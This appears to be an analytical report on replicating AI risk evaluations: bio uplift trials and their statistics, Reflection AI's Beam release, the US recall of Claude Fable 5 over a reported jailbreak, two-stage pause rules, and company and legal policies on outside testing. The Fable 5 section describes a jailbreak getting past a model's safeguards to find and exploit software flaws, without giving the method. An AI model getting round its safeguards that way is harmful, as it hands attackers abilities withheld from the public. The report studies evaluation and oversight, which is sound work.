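Researchers can also learn from the records of an old trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA at a computer before assembling them by hand. Active Site had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

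But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempts. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may have been better with their hands, so the rate for everyone could be lower than 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse on badly written prompts. This is good evidence that repeating the trial with current models could reveal more uplift. It can't show how much more, because better advice helps only if novices follow it and can do the manual work.

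Researchers can also use benchmarks to compare generations of models, if they look at the individual questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real-world risks. An average score across all tasks would understate this progress, because newer models can't improve on questions that older ones already answered correctly.

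### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Active Site planned its trial to detect a much larger effect than a doubling from 6.6%. Based on pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and the trial lost most of its power because so few people succeeded.

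Suppose AI doubles the success rate from the observed 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group, for 80% power with the usual two-sided test, is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold and the 0.84 sets the power. Filling in the rates gives

7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 320.

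That is more than four times the size of Active Site's groups. With about 76 people per group, the trial would have detected a doubling only a little over a quarter of the time. Active Site used a one-sided test, which has somewhat more power, and calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Active Site could also have gained statistical power by choosing a task that more people finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend the opposite, a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any success stands out. This works if a fair number of people succeed with the model. If almost nobody does, the trial can't distinguish a useless model from one that helps a little. The researchers also suggest letting participants continue to the next part of a task after failing the previous one, so that an early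 failure doesn't hide how the model might have helped with later parts.

### Showing that an effect is small

Active Site's result is often summarised as "no significant difference", which only means that the trial didn't rule out zero. A developer that wants to claim safety has to rule out a dangerous effect. Equivalence testing does this. Before the trial, researchers set a margin, the largest uplift they would accept. Afterwards, they conclude that any uplift is acceptably small only if the whole confidence interval lies below that margin. (A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but it doesn't matter for safety if AI makes novices worse.)

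An equivalence test reverses the effect of a small sample. A developer that recruits too few people for an ordinary test will probably find nothing significant and can present that as reassurance. With an equivalence test, the same small sample gives a confidence interval so wide that it crosses the margin, and the developer can't claim safety.

In the Active Site trial, the success rate with AI was 1.4 percentage points lower than without it, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The trial would pass with a margin of 15 points, which METR uses as an example of a larger uplift that would matter, but fail with a margin of 5 points. As a ratio, the result rules out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. Whether the data support a claim of safety depends on the margin, so researchers have to fix it before they see the data. Active Site's paper mentions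 no such margin.

The margin should depend on how much harm the uplift could do, even if that makes the trial impractical. If 1,000 people attempted a dangerous procedure, raising their success rate from 6.6% to 8.6% would add 20 successes. A trial would need about 2,750 people per group to detect a rise that small. A developer that can't run such a trial needs another reason to think the model is safe, such as strong safeguards, and shouldn't widen the margin to make the trial affordable.

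A weakness of equivalence testing is that careless work tends to make the groups look alike. A developer could find no difference between the groups by recruiting unmotivated participants, teaching them little about AI or setting an impossible task. Active Site took care to avoid this, but 40% of its AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to analyse, and four people in the internet group admitted to some use of AI. Neither clearly explains the result, since people who used the models more did no better in the cell task, and removing the four people changed none of the conclusions.

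To protect against careless work, a trial could include a third group that gets help known to work, such as an experienced biologist on call. If this group did no better than the internet group, the trial could not detect useful help from any source, and its finding about AI would be uninformative.

### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median predictions of 12% success for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual success rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with predictions of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

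The trial had too few people to rule out a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. But if the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. At the 16% that superforecasters predicted, it would have been about 0.4%. The result is therefore strong evidence against the large effect that most experts expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

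The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is a small change after such a surprise, but it may be reasonable. The definition includes laboratory accidents, which may have little to do with whether novices can use AI. A deliberate attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get the materials. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate rose only to 0.7%. An evaluator who treated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory as a fivefold rise in the risk of an outbreak would go well beyond what these forecasters believe.

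Recording such estimates in advance also makes it harder for forecasters to explain away a surprising result. If somebody repeats the trial and finds a fivefold uplift, the forecasters have already said how much it should worry them. They expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because the forecasters made them before SecureBio and RAND found how many of the old models' mistakes had disappeared.

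### A small trial behind the release of Beam

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how a developer used one of these trials in a release decision. The American company was preparing to publish the weights of Beam, its first open model. An outside provider recruited people without a science background to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. They had five hours and could use only the AI model assigned to them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. A specialist scored the plans against a rubric with 14 weighted items, which Nemesys Insights had developed with outside experts.

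The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6. The median was zero in both, because nine of ten Beam plans and eight of ten Kimi K3 plans scored nothing. One Kimi K3 participant scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference was not statistically significant and that the trial had too few people for precise estimates. It still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

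The trial can't support that conclusion. No group worked with the internet alone, so the trial measured only the difference between two models. Ten people per group are also too few to rule out occasional success. If one novice in ten could write a high-scoring plan with Beam, a group of ten would still produce no such plan about 35% of the time. The group would need 29 people for a 95% chance of producing at least one. The median is also a poor guide, since a single capable attacker could do great harm. The participant who scored 56 deserved a closer look, perhaps with a second grader and a larger group using Kimi K3.

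Refusals may explain part of the gap between the models. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If Beam's participants scored badly because the model refused their requests, the result is weak evidence of how much biology knowledge Beam has. Users can train the refusals away once the weights are public. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 open models compared. The human expert reference was 31%.

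Besides the trial, Reflection AI used knowledge tests, tasks in which the model worked with tools, and an outside evaluation. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model added little to what other open models already offered. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 tests that claim more directly than comparing it with the internet, so the trial's design suits the company's purpose. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each can show that its model adds little while the total risk from open models keeps rising. To measure that rise, developers would have to keep an internet-only group in every trial.

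## Acting before a replication is finished

Reflection AI could have fixed most of the faults in its trial by recruiting more people and adding an internet-only group, but the results might have arrived months after the planned release. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks to decide whether to release a model. They have to act on unconfirmed evidence, so they need a way to correct the decision later.

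### Trials on their own timetable

In METR's retrospective on biology testing, Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes scheduling slow studies independently of individual model releases. Developers would still run quick tests on every new model, and researchers would run an in-depth trial of several models about every six months, and more often later. The trials would show whether the quick tests still predict what people can do with a model. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If governments needed constant evidence, researchers could keep one trial open and recruit new participants as models came out. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, not cost.

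Under this plan, most models would still be released before their trial. If an eight-week trial started every 26 weeks, the next trial after a model's release would start 13 weeks later on average and finish eight weeks after that. The average time from release to the end of the trial would be about five months, and the longest about eight months, not counting the analysis.

Righetti accepts the delay only where a developer can largely reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model with private weights needs stronger safeguards, the developer can tighten them. A few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The delay is also unacceptable if the harm in the meantime could be too great or the next trial is too far away.

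In the running example, releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and a needless pause does 1. Suppose the 100 units build up evenly over two years. If a trial reveals the danger after five months and the developer then stops the harm, the total is only about 21 units. If the trial misses a fifth of dangerous models, the average rises to about 37. Being able to reverse the release therefore raises the bar for pausing from a 1% probability of danger to about 2.7%. One clean result on the quick test lowers that probability from 10% to 2.4%, so the developer could release the model and let the next trial check it. The developer would need a second clean result before release if no trial were coming.

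The margin is thin, and harm may not build up evenly, because someone could carry out an attack in the first week. The calculation also assumes that the trial takes place. A developer that releases a model on the promise of a trial and then doesn't run it on time should have used the 1% bar.

### Why published weights fail the condition

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the copies, so a trial that finds danger comes too late to prevent harm from that model. The harm from a miss stays at 100 units and the bar at 1%, however soon the trial finishes. Published models can also become more dangerous over time. Righetti notes that outsiders may need months to develop tools that make a model more useful, so a test at release can understate how dangerous the copies will be a year later.

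A developer could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only after the next trial. That would delay the benefits of open weights by several months, and a rival might publish a similar model in the meantime. But the developer would have the trial's results before making the irreversible decision to publish the weights, and it could still correct its earlier decision to host the model.

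Even if the weights stay private, a release isn't fully reversible. Users keep whatever they have learned from the model, and competitors can train their own models on its answers (distillation).

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners.

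Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

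The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. A few hours later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

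Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks considered a flaw that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he refused.

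Other officials described a loss of trust. One told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). The administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Mythos reached a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that the decision had no interagency review because it didn't require one.

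Anthropic disputed most of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, the company wrote that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It described the flaws as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Sources close to Anthropic said that the government had approved the release and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

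Anthropic also argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, developers could release almost no new models. That is right, since no developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. But officials claimed more specifically that this jailbreak gave the public the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. If that was true, a recall was much easier to justify.

Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with the government. The company tested weaker models and found that at least three could identify the same flaws and all eight it tried could write the same exploit. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June, the government let a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned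 the next day.

Anthropic is outsiders' only source for the comparison with weaker models and the 99% figure. Its post lists the models it tested but doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rates. CAISI's verdict that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong also comes from that post. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But she got the report from Anthropic, and reading it doesn't replicate the test.

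The government's main technical claim, that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's hacking abilities, is no better supported by published evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Axios reports only that at least five other companies called officials. The government had something close to an independent replication if the six companies found the flaw separately, but only one finding if the other five were passing on Amazon's report or their worries about it.

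The end of the recall didn't settle the question either, because officials who thought the first alarm was mistaken and officials who thought Anthropic had fixed a real danger could both have supported lifting the controls. Lutnick credited his department's evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", and by then Anthropic had added the new filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity.

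### What a quick re-run could have settled

A re-run could have answered some of the disputed questions within days. But Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* points to another motive that no test of the jailbreak could have addressed.

| Disputed question | Anthropic's side | The government's side | Could a re-run answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
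| Did the jailbreak open Mythos-level abilities? | No, it gave only minor findings | Yes, it got past the guardrails around them | Yes |
| Could weaker models do the same? | Yes | No other model reaches Mythos's level | Yes, for the tasks tested |
| Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem? | No, and the first call gave no details | Yes | No |
| Had a group linked to China used Mythos? | Officials didn't raise this when discussing the jailbreak | They suspected so | No |

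Repeating Amazon's tasks on weaker models would not have been enough. If the tasks were easy, every model would pass, and the result wouldn't show whether the jailbreak could also unlock something harder. Anthropic says the jailbreak did not, but the comparisons it describes all use the flaws in Amazon's report.

A better re-run would use harder tasks and three set-ups: Mythos 5, which should succeed; a weaker public model, which should mostly fail; and Fable 5 with the jailbreak. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60% of the tasks and the weaker model 10%. CAISI could run 20 tasks and decide in advance to call the jailbreak serious if Fable 5 solved at least six. If the jailbreak let Fable 5 do as well as Mythos 5, CAISI would miss it about 0.2% of the time. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker model, CAISI would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. If the jailbreak worked only partly and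 Fable 5 could solve 30% of the tasks, CAISI would miss it about 42% of the time and would need more tasks.

The case for a full recall would have been much weaker if Fable 5 had matched only the weaker model, because withdrawing a model prevents little harm when attackers can do the same things with models that stay on the market. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, gives this as the reason the restriction was hard to sustain. Anthropic could hardly have called the order a misunderstanding, as it did on 12 June, if Fable 5 had performed like Mythos 5.

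A re-run might not have prevented the order, given the distrust and the suspicions about China. The government also had a reasonable case for acting before one could be finished, because a few days without a new model would do little harm compared with giving hackers Mythos. The way it acted is harder to defend. The order covered everything the models could do, although the complaint was about hacking. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their concerns. But neither they nor Lutnick announced a test it had to pass or a deadline for running one.

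### Adding safeguards instead of withdrawing a model

Anthropic also relied on unconfirmed evidence when it decided in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the model's better test scores and the views of outside red-teamers, some of whom said the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested. The company also wrote that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to tell which side it is on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but "we can't rule it out".

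That is a much lower standard of proof than the company demanded from the government a year later. The difference is mostly reasonable, because the later measure disrupted users far more. At first, the filters for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, and customers got the model on time. The recall of Fable 5 took away a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use, and it also stopped vetted security teams from using Mythos 5. But the company also had more to gain from the first decision, since adding safeguards let it release Opus 4 without waiting for an answer.

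Anthropic could act quickly in 2025 because it had started preparing the stronger protections after releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it knew whether the next one would need them. Righetti recommends that all developers prepare early, because such filters probably take months to build. If a developer waits until a trial shows that its model is dangerous, withdrawing the model may be its only option.

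The safeguards also needed testing. Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. By the release of Opus 4, one researcher had earned $25,000 for finding one, and Anthropic had fixed the flaw. In explaining the decision, the company said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it set no date for finishing.

### A rule in two stages

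The two cases suggest that one credible finding is enough to justify a short, reversible measure, as long as someone other than the finder tries to reproduce the finding by a fixed date. The measure would then lapse if the replication failed and be strengthened if it succeeded.

To be credible, a finding should come with a written account detailed enough for a government institute and the developer to repeat the test. The account should also compare the model with those already available. Anthropic is drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that could help here. It rates a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Developers benefit from low scores, so someone else should assign them.

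The first measure should depend on how strong the finding is. In the running example, one positive result raises the probability of danger to 47%. If a dangerous model does 100 units of harm over two years, it does about 1.9 in two weeks, so the expected harm over two weeks is about 0.9 units. A two-week measure is then worthwhile if it would do less than about 1.7 units of harm if the model is safe, so even a full withdrawal that does 1 unit of harm would be justified. If a weaker finding left the probability at 10%, the limit would fall to about 0.2 units. Blocking one type of request might stay under that limit, but withdrawing the whole model would not.

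Two weeks should be long enough to re-run an automated test or a jailbreak. A new team may need several weeks to repeat expert red-teaming. Replicating an uplift study might have to wait for the next six-monthly trial, so any interim measure has to be mild enough to keep in place until then. Somebody could re-analyse the original data within days, which would at least catch calculation and scoring errors.

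The re-run has to be strong enough to detect the danger if it exists. If the second study is no better than the first and finds no danger, the probability in the running example falls only from 47% to 16%, and the measure shouldn't lapse. A negative result on the 20-task test would lower it to about 0.1% if the jailbreak unlocked either everything or nothing, and a positive result would raise it to about 99%. Those figures assume that the two tests share no faults.

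When a re-run confirms the danger, the measure should stay in place until the developer has fixed the problem and an outsider has tested the fix. That test should include variations on the original technique, because a filter trained to block one jailbreak may not stop a slightly different one. A permanent ban should wait for an independent replication, since a re-run can repeat a flaw in the original tasks.

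The rule also has to cover what happens if nobody reports in time. The measure should stay if the developer caused the delay and lapse if the institute did. If it always lapsed, a developer could escape it by withholding access to the model, and if it always stayed, an institute could keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

Under this rule, officials could have acted on Fable 5 on 12 June, but they would have had to give Anthropic the evidence in writing and first consider blocking cybersecurity requests. Anthropic could have sent those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as it already did with the requests its safeguards caught. CAISI would have had until 26 June to finish its re-run. The actual recall ended only five days after that, so the rule's main benefits would have been a narrower measure and a result that other developers could learn from.

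### How the rule could fail

A rival could misuse the first stage to keep a competitor's model off the market. If each alarm removed the model for two weeks, 26 consecutive alarms would keep it off for a year. Motives can be hard to judge. Amazon, for example, develops its own models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion invested, and a major supplier of its computing. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls.

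It is therefore better to judge the evidence than the motive. Whoever raises an alarm should hand over the materials, disclose any financial interest, and leave the re-run to someone else. A second alarm about the same model should require new data. Punishing everyone whose finding fails to replicate would discourage honest reports. Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

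Deadlines can slip for ordinary reasons too. Many drug companies have missed the dates for their confirmatory trials after accelerated approval. AISI could not have re-run its highest-risk cyber tests during its security pause in 2026, so the rule should name a second institute in advance. The developer's incentives also depend on the first measure. A developer whose model is off the market wants a quick answer, but one selling its model with a mild safeguard may be happy to wait.

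An emergency measure can also outlast the emergency. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request while the recall was in force. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

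Mild measures may last longest, because few people have a strong reason to remove them. Each extra filter blocks some legitimate work in biology or security, but the developer takes a risk by switching it off. Sometimes the filter should stay, for example if the next model is clearly more capable, but the developer or government should then have to justify keeping it with evidence about that model, because the original finding was about a different one.

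## Writing a replication requirement into company policy and law

A rule for handling alarms works only if developers and governments agree on it before the first alarm. As of early December 2026, none of the main company policies or laws makes releasing or withdrawing a model depend on independent replication. Several call for some outside evaluation, but most let the developer decide what to do about the result.

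### What companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most detailed. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models' dangers, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one.

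"Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. A model could therefore cross both of Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review.

The reviewers read a nearly complete copy of the report and comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and redactions, but they don't have to run any tests. Their comments may also come too late to affect the decision, because Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it may later require the reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the reviewers' findings don't bind them. If their decision relies heavily on a comparison with rivals'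 models, the board and the trust must approve the report too.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves more to the company's discretion. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. It describes their work as a supplement to its own tests. These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising them after a model came near its critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind may use outside evaluators under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework if it needs their expertise to judge how close a model is to a threshold.

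Anthropic and OpenAI have also started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and wants legislation to cover them along with testing and auditing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups, who will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

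Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice selective reporting, but they are less suited to independent replication because they work in the developer's own test environment and may repeat its faults.

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check that each company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An auditor could do that without retesting what a model can do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

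*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 rating by SaferAI, suggests that weak commitments are normal. SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that matters most for replication.

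The scores cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later, so its 34% applies to the earlier version.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a second evaluation. Its AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by signing the code of practice. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed or they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. They must give the evaluators' reports to the Commission's AI Office.

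However, the code doesn't require the outside test to differ from the developer's. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. A developer might therefore satisfy the code with anything from a re-run of its own question set to a new test by a separate team.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can therefore take binding action on a bad result without replicating it first.

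California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers can choose how much outside testing to promise, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. California could therefore, in principle, enforce a replication requirement that a company wrote into its framework. The threat of a fine might discourage companies from making precise promises. The maximum fine is also less than the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial, so a developer that had promised a similar trial might save money by skipping it and paying a single fine. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027.

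The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June called for a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor reports that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government is keeping the criteria, the evaluators and the list of companies secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a government test is a re-run, a new test or a review of the developer's paperwork.

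None of these rules explicitly requires a re-run or an independent replication. They differ in the role they give outsiders and in the possible consequences of a bad result.

| Rule | Role of outsiders | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Review of some Risk Reports | The company decides |
| OpenAI's framework | Tests when OpenAI thinks they are warranted | The company decides |
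| Google DeepMind's framework | Optional tests | The company decides |
| EU code and AI Act | Tests required, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict the model |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | The developer describes their role | No automatic consequence |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary government reviews | None under the order itself |

The government can still act by other means, as it did when it used export controls to force the recall of Fable 5.

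### A model clause

A company could put the following clause in its policy, and a legislature could adapt it:

> Before [decision], the developer must obtain [number] evaluations of the claim that [claim], including at least one from an evaluator that passes [test of independence]. Each evaluator must register its analysis with [registry] before testing and report by [deadline]. If a result is missing or the results conflict, [default]. [Payer] must fund the evaluators. The developer must publish [list].

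The claim to be replicated has to be narrow enough for two teams to test the same thing. "The model is safe" is too vague. Claims about ability should be separate from claims about safeguards, because a model may have a dangerous ability that its safeguards stop most people from using.

Each clause should cover one decision, because a short, mild restriction needs less evidence than a release or a permanent ban.

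A fixed number of evaluations is easy to enforce but may be too low or too high for a particular model. A developer could instead promise to test until the probability of danger falls below 1%, but it could reach that figure by assuming a low starting probability. A sensible compromise is to require at least two evaluations, and more if the probability is still above 1% when calculated from inputs an outsider has approved.

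The test of independence should cover both the people and the method. Anthropic's rules for reviewers are a good start on the people. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have a close personal relationship with anyone there. But Anthropic rules out only teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on it and similar companies. A team that got 90% of its revenue from them might still pass, so the clause should set a limit, such as 20% from any one developer. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. For the method, the evaluator should use its own tasks, prompts and graders, and list anything it shares with the developer.

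Anthropic's experience suggests that the policy shouldn't name specific tests. In 2024, the company stopped committing to particular evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed often and fixed ones could miss new risks. If evaluators register each analysis shortly before testing, they can use the best current test but can't change the pass mark after seeing the results.

The time limit should start when the evaluator gets the final model, or a developer could use up the time by delaying access. The developer also has to keep that exact version available. Charnock and colleagues note that to replicate a result, evaluators need stable access to the same model, even after an update replaces it.

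When results conflict, the clause should not allow a majority vote. Two clean results would outvote one positive result, but in the running example it takes three to bring the probability of danger below 1%. Someone other than the developer should decide whether a fault in one test explains the difference.

The developer should pay, since it profits from the release, but it shouldn't choose the evaluator. It could pay into a common fund, and a government institute could assign evaluators and pay them from that fund. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and they call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A common fund would help with both, though the institute would then need protection from political pressure.

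The evaluator should be free to publish its verdict without the developer's approval. Anthropic's reviewers can already do this, except for confidential information, and they also comment on whether the company's redactions are justified. Each result should also have an expiry condition, because a new tool or a weaker safeguard can make a model more dangerous within days. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

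### The clause for a release and for a pause

The release version below covers a claim like Anthropic's judgment that a model has not reached the company's CB-2 threshold. The pause version applies the two-stage rule to an alarm like the one over Fable 5.

| Part | Release | Pause trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Without safeguards, the model can't replace a leading weapons specialist on an agreed set of harmless stand-in tasks | A jailbreak gives the public hacking abilities reserved for vetted users |
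| Decision | General release on the developer's servers | Block the affected requests, then withdraw the model, then ban it |
| Number | Two clean evaluations, including one independent replication | One written finding for the block, a successful re-run for withdrawal, an independent replication for a ban |
| Independence | No stake in the developer or its rivals; own tasks, prompts and graders | Neither the finder nor the developer does the re-run; the replication follows the release rules |
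| Registered analysis | Main outcome and pass mark, lodged with a government institute before testing | Tasks and pass mark, such as six of 20 tasks, lodged before the re-run |
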